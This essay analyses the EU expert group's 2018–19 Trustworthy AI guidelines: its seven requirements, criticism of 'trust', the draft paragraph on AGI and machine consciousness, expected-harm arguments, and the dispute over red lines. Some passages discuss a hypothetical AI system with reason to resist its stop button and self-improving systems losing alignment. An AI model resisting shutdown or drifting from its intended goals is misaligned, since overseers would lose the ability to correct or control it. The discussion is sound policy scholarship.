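The group said its framework should apply differently in different settings, since a system that recommends songs does not raise the same sensitivities as one that recommends a critical medical treatment. The table below compares a song recommender, a system that looks for tumours in lung scans, and a hypothetical general system that designs its own successors. The entries are examples of what someone applying the seven requirements might ask for, not the group's own answers.

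| Requirement | Song recommender | Lung scan system | Self-improving general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Listeners can switch off personal suggestions | Doctors can overrule the result | Staff can stop the process |
| Technical robustness and safety | A list of popular songs appears if the system fails | The hospital tests it on patients it has never seen | The company tests each generation and guards it against theft |
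| Privacy and data governance | The service protects listening histories | The hospital protects medical records | The company controls the training data |
| Transparency | The app explains why a song appeared | The doctor can see which part of the scan mattered | Engineers keep a record of each design decision |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Musicians in small languages get a fair chance | It works equally well for men and women | Testers look for bias, without knowing the future uses |
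| Societal and environmental well-being | The company considers musicians' incomes | The hospital checks that doctors keep their skills | The company considers jobs and energy use |
| Accountability | Listeners can complain | Patients can get compensation | A named person is responsible, and outsiders can audit |

A mistake by the song recommender wastes three minutes of a listener's time. But the group pointed out that records of behaviour can reveal a person's sexual orientation, religion or politics, and years of listening history might do so too. Privacy is therefore the most important requirement here, and the company can meet it with ordinary precautions.

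The framework works best for cases like the lung scan system. The draft specifically warns against putting images of the same person in both the training data and the test data. If a hospital had ten scans from each of 1,000 patients, shuffled all 10,000 and set aside a fifth for testing, almost every patient in the test set would also be in the training set, and the system could score well by recognising patients' ribs rather than detecting tumours. A hospital that followed the guidelines would divide the data by patient and find out how well the system detects tumours in new patients.

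In the draft, the group also noted that small changes to the data can lead an image system to confuse a school bus with an ostrich, so the hospital should test for such errors. If the system cannot give a reliable answer, it should hand over to a radiologist. The group wanted people using AI at work to be free to depart from its recommendations. These safeguards all rely on the hospital's knowledge of what the system is for, who the patients are, what a correct diagnosis looks like, and which doctor is in charge.

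The guidelines would still apply to a company that was building the self-improving system in its own laboratory and had no customers yet, because the group's definition of AI practitioners includes people who research and design AI. The two requirements most relevant to safety would also lead the company to take several useful precautions.

Under human oversight, the group asked for more testing and stricter governance as a system gains autonomy. Its draft checklist asks whether self-learning systems have a "stop button" and who is responsible for keeping them under human control. A footnote describes five levels of autonomy, and at the highest the group thought some legal framework and international conventions "necessary and desirable". Under robustness and safety, and in its list of technical methods, it suggested:

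- setting limits on a system's behaviour, with a separate process to monitor them
- building in a fail-safe shutdown
- testing throughout the system's life, especially after deployment
- planning for attacks, errors and misuse

The group also wanted assurance that systems would keep behaving as intended when they received less feedback, which is close to an alignment problem. A company that had taken none of these precautions would clearly fail the assessment. They would be worth having even if the only aim were to prevent a catastrophe, so trustworthy AI did have something to offer on extreme risks.

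A company could satisfy the expert group's whole checklist and still be in great danger. The checklist includes a question about whether there is a stop button, but not about whether the button would work if the system had a reason to prevent its use. Häggström argues, in his discussion of instrumental goals, that a capable system might well have such a reason. The omission hardly matters for an ordinary product such as a music app, which does not resist being uninstalled.

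Safety testing has a similar limit. The group defined safety as a system doing what it is supposed to do without harming users, resources or the environment. A general system has no particular purpose, so testers cannot list its uses and check each one. Results for one generation are also weak evidence about the next. If testing takes two months and the system needs only six weeks to design its successor, the company will have a newer system before it finishes testing the current one. The obvious answer is to make the system wait until testing is finished. A strict reader might find that duty in the group's call for testing throughout the life cycle, but the group did not state it.

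The draft also made the amount of oversight depend on a system's area of application and its impact on people. The laboratory system has no application and has not yet affected anyone, so a manager could honestly decide it needs little oversight even if it were about to become dangerous.

The requirements for trustworthy AI apply to one system at a time. If nine laboratories follow them and a tenth does not, the tenth can still cause a disaster that affects everyone. This is less of a problem with AI that reads lung scans, since a careless hospital mostly harms its own patients.

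The guidelines contain a rule that could stop the company, but only if it considered whether its system might kill everyone. As Smuha explains, the final text provides that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, development, deployment and use "should not proceed in that form". A company that believed its system might kill everyone could hardly call the trade-off acceptable, but none of the seven requirements prompts it to consider that possibility. They also do not prompt it to ask whether the system could suffer, so Metzinger's concern would go unnoticed in all three cases.

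The group was writing for companies and public bodies that needed practical advice about systems they already used. The seven requirements suit that purpose well, and AGI did not exist, so it would be unfair to call their limited scope an error. But they are not a complete list of what could go wrong with AI.

### Trust as an economic argument

The group had a commercial reason for choosing trust as its theme. It argued that citizens and consumers might hesitate to use AI that was not demonstrably trustworthy, and that Europe would then miss out on AI's economic and social benefits. The group called its plan to build this trust through ethics "responsible competitiveness", and hoped to turn ethics into "a unique brand of AI", made in Europe.

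According to Smuha, commenters found the phrase "made in Europe" too narrow because the same standards should protect Europeans from systems made elsewhere. But the broader commercial argument continued after the final text. Floridi wrote in 2019 that ethics could give the EU a competitive advantage, and warned that companies that innovated first and fixed problems later could provoke a public backlash, as had happened with genetically modified crops.

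In AI4People, Floridi and colleagues counted the underuse of AI as a danger alongside overuse and misuse, and thought "fear, ignorance, misplaced concerns or excessive reaction" could cause underuse. They also proposed an index that would let buyers compare products by trustworthiness as well as price.

This argument is sensible for the first two systems above. If a music service leaks its customers' data, some customers will leave. A hospital may refuse to buy a diagnostic system that makes too many mistakes. Companies therefore have some reason to behave well even without a law.

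The argument is much weaker for catastrophic risks. If a company sells excellent accounting software, and the AI system behind it has a one in a thousand chance of causing a global disaster, the customers get all the benefit while everyone alive bears the risk. Most customers would never hear about the danger, and very few would switch to worse software to reduce a risk they share with eight billion people. So consumer choice would do little to make the company safer, and regulation would be needed.

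The emphasis on underuse might also discourage discussion of extreme scenarios, since frightening stories could reduce uptake. Neither AI4People nor the draft draws that conclusion, and the draft includes a paragraph on longer-term concerns despite the commercial argument.

### The objection to trust

Some critics thought that trust was the wrong idea to build on. *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* (Loi, Gießler and colleagues, 2019), a response to the consultation on the draft, made this argument most fully. Its principal author was Michele Loi of the University of Zurich. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making, and several Swiss academics co-authored and endorsed it.

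They asked what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical". If a lung scan system is accurate, legal and fair, it is hard to think what else it would need to be trustworthy. They also found it unclear who was supposed to trust whom. An engineer may trust a program, and a patient may trust the hospital that uses it, but they need different evidence.

Loi and colleagues also doubted the link between trust and transparency, which the expert group had made central. On their account, trusting somebody partly means relying on them without checking, so a person who inspects every decision of a system does not need to trust it. Most people cannot do this, and their trust is justified only if a more competent and sceptical minority can check on their behalf. Loi and colleagues therefore wanted the expert group to stress legal protection for whistleblowers, as Avin and Belfield did in their own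 response.

Loi and colleagues' most damaging objection is to the claim that people must trust AI before they will use it. They observed that many people use services without knowing that AI is involved, or because they have no alternative. A job applicant cannot refuse the software that sorts applications if every large employer uses it. If people will use AI whether they trust it or not, companies lose much less by ignoring the guidelines, which weakens the commercial case for voluntary ethics.

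The group responded to part of this criticism. Smuha reports a related objection, that trust exists only between people and so cannot apply to a machine. The final text therefore explains that trustworthiness concerns the whole system in its context, including the people and organisations that develop, deploy and use it. This means that both the technology and the people behind it should be trustworthy. The text does not explain what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" and "ethical", or show that trust has to come before use.

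Floridi's 2019 defence of the guidelines was aimed at people who found them weak or too general, and it did not discuss the trust objection. He counted more than 70 sets of principles for AI and worried about a "supermarket" in which companies would pick whichever ethics suited what they were already doing. The guidelines, he argued, gave Europe a common benchmark and vocabulary. This argument is relevant to the trust objection because a shared label can be useful even if philosophers would have preferred another word.

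This answer is good enough for the seven requirements, since the group could have renamed its standard "acceptable AI" without changing its advice to a hospital. The economic argument is easier to challenge, because it depends on people withholding their trust and business.

Developers regularly update AI systems, and Loi and colleagues asked whether a system retrained on slightly different data is still the one people decided to trust. This question matters more for advanced AI than they may have intended. It has little practical importance for a music app, but a lot for a system that designs its own successors, because evidence that people could trust the first generation might not apply to the fifth. The group's answer was to repeat the assessment throughout a system's life, which works as long as the system changes slowly enough for people to keep up.

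Loi and colleagues complained that the draft gave no scientific basis for its paragraph on longer-term concerns. They warned that including "merely hypothetical ideas of long-term harm" could weaken the document's respectability and practical relevance.

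## The paragraph on longer-term concerns, from draft to final text

Loi and colleagues objected to section 5.5 of the draft guidelines, "Potential longer-term concerns". The section is a single paragraph of five sentences, and its four footnotes take up more space than its text. It comes last among the draft's critical concerns, after identification without consent, covert AI systems, citizen scoring and lethal autonomous weapons.

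### What the group wrote in December 2018

The High-Level Expert Group on AI put two warnings on this part of the draft, and in both it asked the public for specific input. The first, at the top of the list, covers all five concerns. The group reported "lively discussions" there and no agreement on how far the listed areas raised concerns. The second covers only the longer-term paragraph, which the group called "highly controversial". So members disagreed about weapons that choose their own targets, but apparently disagreed more about AGI.

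The warnings probably made the paragraph easier to publish. The group described the draft as a working document that did not commit individual members to specific points, so a member who thought AGI was a fantasy could let the paragraph go out for comment. That member would have had more reason to object to the final version, which everyone would sign.

The paragraph on longer-term concerns fits badly under its heading, because the group introduced critical concerns as "particular uses or applications, sectors or contexts" of AI that run counter to its rights and principles. Police who scan faces in a crowd are using AI in this sense, but a general system in a laboratory may have no use yet, and its builders may have broken no principle.

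It also differs from the other four in its recommendations. The group wrote that developers of covert systems should make sure people can find out they are dealing with a machine, and that developers of scoring systems should offer a way to opt out. On weapons, it backed a European Parliament resolution. On longer-term concerns, it wrote only that a risk-assessment approach "invites us" to keep them in consideration and to invest resources in reducing uncertainty, without naming anyone who should do this. In the summary of guidance at the end of the chapter, the group asked readers to remain vigilant for areas of critical concern but did not say that AGI was one of them.

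The group opened the paragraph with the reassurance that all current AI is domain-specific and needs well-trained people to specify its targets precisely. The claim about domains was a fair description of AI in 2018. But a precise target can still be the wrong one, like the hospital's shorter waiting list, so alignment was already a practical problem with narrow systems. By mentioning it only in a footnote about AGI, the group made it look like a distant problem.

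It also described its examples as seeming to belong to "the very distant future", but gave no date. The phrase could mean 30 years or 300, which affects how soon work should start. If AGI arrives in 40 years and learning how to align it takes 30 years of research, even people who agree that AGI is distant would have to start within ten years.

### The three examples

The group named three possible developments and explained each in a footnote.

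| Example | Harm described in the footnote | What the footnote asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial consciousness | Large amounts of suffering in the machines, which might also need rights | Nothing, though it notes that laboratories are already working towards it |
| Artificial moral agents | Loss of human responsibility, autonomy and self-determination | Nothing |
| Unsupervised recursively self-improving AGI | Loss of alignment with human values | Research that follows safety conditions and an "ethics of risk" |

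The footnote on consciousness follows Metzinger's argument about artificial suffering so closely that he probably wrote it or supplied the material, although the group did not credit individual authors. The group noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan had openly set the goal of building artificial consciousness, which makes the subject less remote than the paragraph suggests. The result might be very distant, but there was already research for governments to regulate.

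The group worried about who would be responsible for the actions of artificial moral agents, which act on their own moral judgements. If a court used an artificial judge that developed its own idea of a fair sentence, it would be hard to say who should answer for an unjust one. This is a serious legal problem, but an appeal court could overturn the sentence and the government could withdraw the system. It would become an existential risk only if people handed over most important decisions and could never take them back, a possibility the group did not discuss.

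The footnote on AGI comes closest to discussing existential risk. The group wrote that a recursively self-improving system might lose alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing would guarantee "goal-permanence", meaning that the goals stay the same from one generation to the next.

Even a small chance of error in each generation would add up. If each generation independently has a 99% chance of passing its goals on intact, the original goals have about a 90% chance of surviving 10 generations and about a 37% chance of surviving 100. A team that checked every generation and corrected the errors could do much better, which is presumably why the group specified *unsupervised* self-improvement.

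One reasonable objection is that drift might be rarer than the calculation assumes, because on the Omohundro-Bostrom theory a capable system has reason to protect its goals and would try hard to pass them on. But it might not know how, since it would have to solve the alignment problem for its successor, just as its human designers had to solve it for the system. And if the designers got the original goals wrong, a system that preserved them perfectly would preserve the mistake.

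The footnote covers only designers who start with the right values and lose them along the way. It leaves out designers who never manage to build those values in, criminals who do not try, and a misaligned AGI that is dangerous without improving itself. These omissions matter because a laboratory could rule out self-improvement and still build a dangerous system.

Extinction does not appear in the paragraph or its footnotes. The group wrote that a self-improving AGI might lose alignment, but did not describe what a powerful, misaligned system might do. Readers who already knew the literature could infer this, but a civil servant who did not might imagine something as minor as a rude chatbot. The main text's strongest description of harm, that it "could in some instances be very high", could also apply to a stock-market crash.

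The last sentence of the AGI footnote says researchers should follow the ethics of risk "mentioned above", but the draft has no earlier discussion under that name. The closest match is the sentence about a risk-assessment approach in the paragraph itself. The phrase may refer loosely to that sentence, or it may be left over from a longer passage cut before publication.

### The argument from low probability and high harm

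The group's case for taking these scenarios seriously has the following steps:

1. Current AI works in single domains, and people set its targets.
2. Looking further ahead, people can identify serious concerns, though these are speculative.
3. The probability of these scenarios may be very low.
4. The harm in some of them could be very high.
5. People should therefore keep them under consideration and invest in reducing the uncertainty about them.

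The conclusion also needs a premise that the group did not write down, that the importance of a risk depends on how much harm it could do as well as how likely it is. Most people already accept this. For example, families buy fire insurance even though their house will probably never burn down.

The usual way to combine size and likelihood is to multiply them. This gives the *expected harm*, which is the average harm over many repetitions of the same situation. As an invented example, suppose a future system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong and harming 1,000,000 people. The expected harm is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 100 people. By this measure the danger is as important as one that is certain to harm 100 people, although the first will probably harm nobody.

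Now suppose that experts can't agree on the probability, and that it could lie anywhere from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100.

| Probability | Expected number of people harmed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

The expected harm ranges from 1 person to 10,000. A government could reasonably ignore the danger at the low end, but would need a large programme to prevent it at the high end.

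Using the middle row as a compromise would understate the danger. If every probability in the range is equally likely to be correct, the average probability is about 1 in 200 and the expected harm is about 5,000 people. If every tenfold step is equally likely, so that the true probability is as likely to lie between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the expected harm is about 1,100. In both cases the average depends mostly on the high probabilities, so being very unsure about a danger is not a reason to treat it as small.

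The expected harm would be much larger for an existential risk. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have lived later. This calculation would have made the group's argument much stronger, but the group would have had to mention extinction to use it.

The argument also conflicts with the executive summary, where the group takes it as given that "on the whole, AI's benefits outweigh its risks". That may well be true of AI in hospitals and factories. But if the risks include scenarios with very high harm and unknown probability, the group could not have known whether the benefits outweigh them. The statement makes sense only if it refers to AI that already existed, and the group did not limit it in that way.

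A sceptic will say that this reasoning would also justify acting on absurd claims, because anyone can describe an enormously harmful scenario and challenge others to prove it impossible. Somebody might claim that a new phone network will set off earthquakes that kill everyone. Even at a probability of one in a billion, the expected harm would be eight deaths, and a government that took every such claim seriously would have no time for anything else.

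The best reply is to ask for a mechanism. The person worried about earthquakes cannot explain how radio signals would move rock. The group could explain that a self-improving AGI might go wrong because each generation designs the next, nobody checks the result, and errors accumulate. This does not show that the danger is likely, but people can dispute any part of the account, and researchers can study some parts now, for example by training one system to build another and measuring how well the first system's goals carry over.

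### Probabilities that nobody can compute

The group asked for investment in reducing uncertainty about "long-term risks, unknown unknowns and 'black swans'". In a footnote, it defined a black swan as a high-impact event so rare that it may never have been observed, and concluded that its probability cannot be computed scientifically.

This is a problem for the rest of the paragraph, because if nobody can compute the probability of a self-improving AGI escaping control, nobody can establish that it is very low. The group partly avoided the contradiction by writing only that the probability *may* be very low from today's perspective. But it is hard to see how an event can qualify as "very rare" if nobody can say anything about its probability.

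The footnote is also too strong as a general rule, because engineers regularly estimate the probability of accidents that have never happened. If a chemical plant has two safety valves that each fail once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 1,000,000 uses. This method depends on knowing how often the parts fail and whether they fail independently. Nobody in 2018 had such figures for AGI, so the footnote is fair as a description of the case the group had in mind.

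The group also treated three different things together. An unknown unknown is a danger that nobody has thought of. AGI was not one, because it had been the subject of books and conferences for years, though its probability was unknown. The difference matters in practice because researchers can study a specific scenario, while the only preparation for a danger nobody has imagined is general resilience, such as reserves of food and the ability to shut systems down quickly.

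One way to save the argument is to base it on precaution instead of expected harm. On this view, if a danger is severe and there is a credible account of how it might happen, the lack of a reliable probability does not justify inaction. Precaution supports the group's request much more convincingly than it supports Metzinger's ban on research into artificial consciousness, because the group was asking for far less. If AGI turns out to be impossible, Europe will have paid some researchers to study a problem that did not exist, a small loss compared with giving up a whole field of science.

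The other way is to ask how valuable the missing information would be. Suppose again that the danger would harm 1,000,000 people. A safeguard would prevent it completely, but would also delay useful medical software and so harm 500 people for certain. Experts think the probability of disaster is either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100, and they cannot tell which.

| Expected number of people harmed | If the probability is 1 in 1,000,000 | If the probability is 1 in 100 |
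|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 1 | 10,000 |
| With the safeguard | 500 | 500 |

If the two probabilities are equally plausible, the expected harm without the safeguard is about 5,000 people, so the government should use the safeguard and accept the harm to 500. But if research could first reveal which probability was correct, the government could use the safeguard only when it was needed, and the expected harm would be halfway between 1 and 500, or about 250. The research would therefore reduce the expected harm by about 250 people, and the government should fund it unless its drawbacks outweigh that benefit.

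The example also shows that the government doesn't need a precise estimate of the danger of AGI. The safeguard is worth using if there is more than about a 5% chance that the higher probability is right, so officials only have to judge whether a 5% chance is credible. A strict reading of the black-swan footnote would rule out even this judgement, but it would also rule out everyday decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella on an unfamiliar island.

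Information is valuable only if it can change a decision and arrives in time. The group's proposal is weakest here, because it called for investment in research but did not say which decisions would depend on the findings. It could have said, for instance, that if researchers found a system able to design its own successors without supervision, the developer should stop until outside experts had examined it. The proposal also did not say how much to spend, who should do the research, or when anyone should look at the results.

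Without an accepted theory of consciousness, research might also fail to settle whether a machine is conscious. Researchers could spend a lot of money on tests for machine suffering and still disagree about whether a positive result meant anything. AGI is easier in this respect, because people can observe whether a system is general, whether it builds successors, and whether it does what they intended.

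### Replies to the consultation

The group twice asked the public about these concerns. The European Commission does not break down the comments on the draft by paragraph, so there is no official count of how many people discussed section 5.5 or which side they took.

Giacomo Tesio did so in *About European Draft for AI Ethics Guidelines*, a reply he also posted on the programmers' site DEV Community. He thought the paragraph showed "the usual sci-fi based fears", which he called the flip side of the current hype. He argued that artificial consciousness would be much easier to fake than to build. He was more afraid of semi-autonomous weapons in the hands of the few people who hold most of the planet's wealth. He included among these weapons any tool that can direct attention, manipulate feelings or manufacture mass opinion.

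His point about faking consciousness is a good one. A company could sell lonely people a companion that pretends to suffer when they try to cancel their subscription, which supports his view that manipulation by people is the more urgent danger. If many products pretended to suffer, it would also be harder to recognise one that really did, and that is a reason to study artificial consciousness sooner.

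The "sci-fi" label is a weaker argument. Novelists have written about nuclear war, pandemics and voyages to the Moon, so a subject's appearance in fiction does not show whether it will happen. Tesio also discussed only one of the three examples, and did not respond to the footnote about AGI losing alignment, which gives a mechanism and does not depend on consciousness.

Some of his other suggestions would have helped with the risks he dismissed. He wanted the group to put "do no harm" ahead of "do good", and to prefer simpler and safer solutions wherever they exist, as doctors do. A laboratory that followed this rule would think hard before building a self-improving system when an ordinary one would be enough.

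He also proposed a principle of ultimate human accountability, under which at least one person must always answer for the problems machines cause. This is close to the worry in the group's footnote on artificial moral agents, but his reason was different. He thought "autonomous" was mostly a flattering word for software that is expensive to debug. A strict rule that someone must always answer in court would still deal with much of the problem, whether or not machines can make moral judgements. It would do little against an extinction risk, because no court would remain to enforce it.

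Loi and colleagues, who asked for a scientific basis, objected more carefully than Tesio. The group had a partial answer, since its argument depends on the probability of AGI being unknown, not on a prediction that AGI will arrive. But it cited no research to support the footnotes on consciousness, moral agents or AGI. A few references to published work on AI safety would have met some of the criticism with very little effort.

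Industry had reason to dislike the paragraph too, though the evidence is indirect. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank, objected to the negative tone of the whole draft. It argued that European students would avoid careers in AI if people demonised its developers, and that the guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress". This criticism fits a paragraph about machines losing alignment with human values, but it could equally apply to the passages on surveillance or weapons.

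The complaint about tone seems exaggerated, since the document begins by calling AI one of the most transformative forces of the time and says its benefits outweigh its risks. The complaint does, however, fit the group's own commercial concern about uptake.

Other organisations sent replies to the draft as a whole. Bitkom, which describes itself as Europe's largest digital association, sent *Consultation on Ethics Guideline for Trustworthy AI*. The EHF, a federation of humanist organisations, also contributed. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, spent three weeks on its response, which nine experts on ethical, legal and social issues wrote and submitted through the European AI Alliance. The announcements of these replies do not mention longer-term concerns, so they do not show what industry or academia thought about those concerns.

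Some of the people with the strongest interest in long-term risk, including Avin and Belfield, did not comment on the paragraph. Haggstrom commented on the draft in January 2019, and his support for Metzinger's later complaints suggests that he wanted more on the subject. Tesio, and Loi and colleagues, addressed the paragraph directly and wanted less. Three replies out of more than 500 cannot show where the majority stood, especially since people are more likely to write to a consultation about things they dislike.

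### The redraft and the final text

The group had very little time to deal with the comments. Metzinger (2019) included the timetable in his slides for a panel on 19 March 2019, which the European Parliament hosts on its website:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Consultation closes |
| 14 February | Meeting to seek agreement in principle on Chapters I and II |
| 25 February | Meeting to seek agreement in principle on Chapter III, the checklist |
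| 18–19 March | Meeting to settle outstanding points and finish the text |
| 20 March | Delivery to the Commission |

The longer-term paragraph was in Chapter I, so the plan allowed 13 days between the end of the consultation and the meeting that was supposed to agree on it. In that time somebody had to process more than 500 comments, identify the main disputes and prepare a revised draft. Members then had to discuss two chapters at one meeting. They had disagreed about the paragraph for months and were unlikely to improve it much in so little time, and the quickest way to settle such a dispute is to shorten the text until nobody objects.

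Metzinger's slides date from the second day of the meeting that was due to finish the document. He listed AGI and artificial consciousness among the document's "many unsolved issues", along with whether people can really explain what AI systems do. He called the guidelines short-sighted, but thought them "much better than anything China or the USA have" and an excellent first step towards further discussion.

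Metzinger's proposal for that further discussion suggests what serious investment might have looked like. He wanted to set aside 12.5% of the investment in AI for a European ethics hub and a network for education across European universities. This was for the ethics of AI in general, so long-term risk would have received only part of it. Still, his proposal was more specific than the draft, which had asked for resources without naming a sum or an institution.

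Metzinger was harsher after publication. In a newspaper article that Haggstrom quoted the next day, he praised the guidelines' legal foundation in European values but wrote that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks had been destroyed. This complaint is compatible with a final text that still mentions long-term risk but no longer gives much guidance about what people should do about it.

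The following outline of the final wording is provisional and needs checking against the Commission's PDF of 8 April 2019. The group seems to have kept a short paragraph on longer-term concerns:

- It still described AI as domain-specific, but presented long-term concerns as things that people can hypothesise.
- It asked for regular assessment of them, because their impact would be high and their development was uncertain.
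- It moved the examples, including AGI, into a footnote, and added that many people consider them unrealistic.
- It dropped the explanations of machine suffering and lost alignment, and the call to invest resources.
- It moved the critical concerns out of the first chapter to the end of the document, after the checklist.

If this outline is correct, the final guidelines do not ignore long-term risk. Smuha's account of the members' disagreement supports this reading. A group that agreed on assessing long-term risks but not on AGI would probably keep the general point in the text and move the example to a footnote.

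The final text is weaker. The draft gave a reason why AGI might be dangerous, which readers could assess. The final text only names the concerns in a footnote and notes that many people doubt them, without giving reasons. The loss is greatest for artificial consciousness, because most readers would never guess that the worry was about the machines' own suffering.

Regular assessment may be an improvement in one respect. The draft's wording was to keep the concerns in consideration, which a company could do by thinking about them once. A regular assessment at least implies that somebody looks again when the technology changes. That would be useful for AGI, because a probability estimate that seemed sensible in 2019 could be badly out of date a few years later. But the assessment needs an assessor, a timetable and some idea of which findings would lead to action.

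The final requirements contain one more phrase that could apply to long-term risk. The European Commission's summary of the requirement on societal and environmental well-being states that AI should benefit all human beings, "including future generations", and extinction would deprive those generations of any benefit. The summary adds that AI systems must therefore be sustainable and environmentally friendly, so the group appears to have had energy use and climate in mind. It also mentions "other living beings", which would protect animals but probably not a conscious machine.

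## Red lines and the charge of ethics washing

The draft's other four critical concerns were identification without consent, covert AI systems, citizen scoring and lethal autonomous weapons. According to Metzinger, all four began as red lines, but industry members of the expert group got that term removed. He called the outcome *ethics washing*, which means using talk of ethics to look responsible while delaying or avoiding binding rules.

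### What each kind of rule asks of a developer

Suppose a company wants to sell shopping centres a camera system that works out who each customer is from their face.

| Type of rule | What it asks of the company | Can benefits justify going ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Red line against identifying people without consent | Don't build the system | No |
| Critical concern about the same practice | Consider whether this use is justified, and add safeguards such as real consent | Yes |
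| Requirement to protect privacy | Build the system in a certain way, for example by securing the images | The requirement assumes that the system will exist |

A company could fully meet the privacy requirement and still identify thousands of people without their consent. Labelling this a critical concern at least draws attention to the problem, but the company decides what to do about it.

Red lines need sharp boundaries because nobody can argue for an exception afterwards. A ban on "citizen scoring" would have to distinguish it from school marks and driving licences, which the group mentioned in the draft as ordinary kinds of scoring.

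Red lines are most useful where one mistake could harm everybody. If ten laboratories each decide separately whether to run a dangerous experiment, it goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic one is satisfied, even if the other nine are right to worry. A red line that all ten respected would prevent this.

### How the red lines became critical concerns

Klöver and Fanta give the fullest account in *No red lines*, for which they interviewed Metzinger and other members when the guidelines came out. They report that the group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of Zalando to define non-negotiable values. The two held several workshops and drew up a list of red lines that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

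*Eine Frage der Ethik* (Hegemann, 2019), a German newspaper article from the same day, lists further red lines: nobody should create an artificial consciousness, AI systems should not make ethical decisions on their own and act without human control, and experts should always be able to follow an AI system's decisions. So Metzinger brought his proposal on conscious machines into the expert group, as one red line among several. Neither article mentions self-improving AGI as a red line.

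The group still had a sub-group on red lines in October 2018, but by 18 December its draft listed "critical concerns" instead. According to Klöver and Fanta, the final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". The group wrote instead about concerns and tensions, and asked developers to weigh and document trade-offs.

Metzinger blames the industry members. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, who was also in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them.

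She did reply to another reporter, whose May 2019 Wired article was reprinted by the Michael Dukakis Institute as *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*. She said the group's work had been balanced and Europe needed to avoid the misuse of AI without stopping innovation. The same article quotes a public comment on the draft from Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft, who approved of the choice to write "concerns" rather than "red lines". Microsoft had no seat of its own, though DIGITALEUROPE represented it. Kutterer wrote her comment after the draft came out, so it doesn't show who caused the change.

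### The four near-term concerns in the draft

The High-Level Expert Group on AI did not treat the four concerns equally firmly, and in places the wording was close to a prohibition.

The group wanted "proportionate" use of AI to identify people, and a distinction between targeted and mass surveillance. It thought that identification was sometimes desirable, for example to detect fraud or terrorist financing. Where neither existing law nor core values clearly justified identification, developers should assume that people had not consented. The group also observed that people click through consent forms without thinking, and concluded that there was an ethical obligation to invent better ones.

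The passage on covert systems first states that a human "always has to know" whether they are dealing with a machine. The group then weakened this rule by allowing developers either to inform people or to let them ask. A company could therefore run a telephone service with a convincing artificial voice and tell only the callers who asked.

The group objected to authorities rating people's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity" on a large scale, especially if they did so disproportionately or without a legitimate purpose. The word "especially" leaves it unclear whether a proportionate scheme would be acceptable. But a few pages earlier, in its discussion of citizens' rights, the group had written that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". This is effectively a red line, and it shows that members could accept a flat prohibition in one part of the text while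 disagreeing about the same subject in another.

The weapons passage warns of an uncontrollable arms race, then notes that autonomous weapons might reduce collateral damage, for example by sparing children. It ends by supporting a European Parliament resolution of September 2018. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a Vienna philosopher also in the group, later pointed out that the Parliament had adopted it by 566 votes to 47 and called for negotiations on a binding ban. By supporting the resolution, the group came closer to backing a prohibition on weapons than on identification or covert systems.

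A less sinister explanation for the softer label is that the members openly disagreed about these areas, and could hardly declare something forbidden when they couldn't agree whether it was a problem. Metzinger could answer that the industry members caused the disagreement.

### What Metzinger saw and what he inferred

Metzinger is a good witness to what happened in the group because he drafted the list of red lines, heard the objections, and could compare the list with the published text. Pachl supports his account of who objected, though she shared his general view of industry and is not a neutral source. Industry members did not all start from the same position, since Bergmann, who helped write the red lines, worked for a large online retailer.

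In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger described the dispute over weapons in more detail. He said many members wanted restrictions, while others preferred to leave the matter to national governments. Members could hold the second position without sympathising with arms companies, since EU countries control their own defence policy.

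He also recalled that business representatives became evasive when asked what ethical behaviour would mean in practice, and that companies openly threatened to leave Europe if it regulated them. He didn't name the companies or say whether this happened in the group's meetings.

His claims about motives are inferences. He said in the interview that he thought the omission of autonomous weapons from the Commission's proposed AI law was a success for the arms lobby. A year earlier, he and Coeckelbergh had only asked whether the arms industry had intervened, and he gave no new evidence for the stronger claim. He also said that large European companies are not serious about ethics and stage "pseudo-debates" to buy time. Companies could be doing this, but they could also believe that strict rules written in 2019 would be bad.

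He conceded that industry had one good argument, which was that if Europe alone sets high standards, investors and researchers may move to countries with lower ones. The argument would apply strongly to a red line on artificial consciousness, because a laboratory could do the same work elsewhere and the machines would suffer just as much.

### Ethics washing as an argument

Metzinger published the charge in April 2019 in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, where he was introduced as a member of the group accusing it of "ethical white-washing". Metzinger, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, combined several claims that are easier to assess separately:

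- Companies had enough weight in the group to shape the text.
- The text came out vague, and forbade nothing.
- Vague, voluntary guidelines delay binding law.
- The guidelines therefore helped companies to look responsible while they put off regulation.

He did not think ethics washing was peculiar to the expert group. According to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he told European university leaders that you find it "everywhere right now". Wagner had discussed the general idea in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* in 2018, before the guidelines appeared.

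Klöver and Fanta count 23 members from companies and 26 once lobbying associations are included, exactly half of the group. The Commission's membership page and Breton's later figures both put industry as a whole at 23. The difference would have mattered in a vote on the red lines, which would have needed 27 votes to pass. Opposition from 26 industry members would have been enough to defeat them, while opposition from 23 would have left up to 29 votes in favour, two more than needed.

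The group worked by consensus rather than voting, however, so a smaller bloc could have stopped the red lines. Metzinger had the same formal power, but by refusing to sign he risked sinking a text that he thought better than anything else available. A company content with no guidelines would have risked much less, though companies that hoped the guidelines would build trust in their products also had something to lose.

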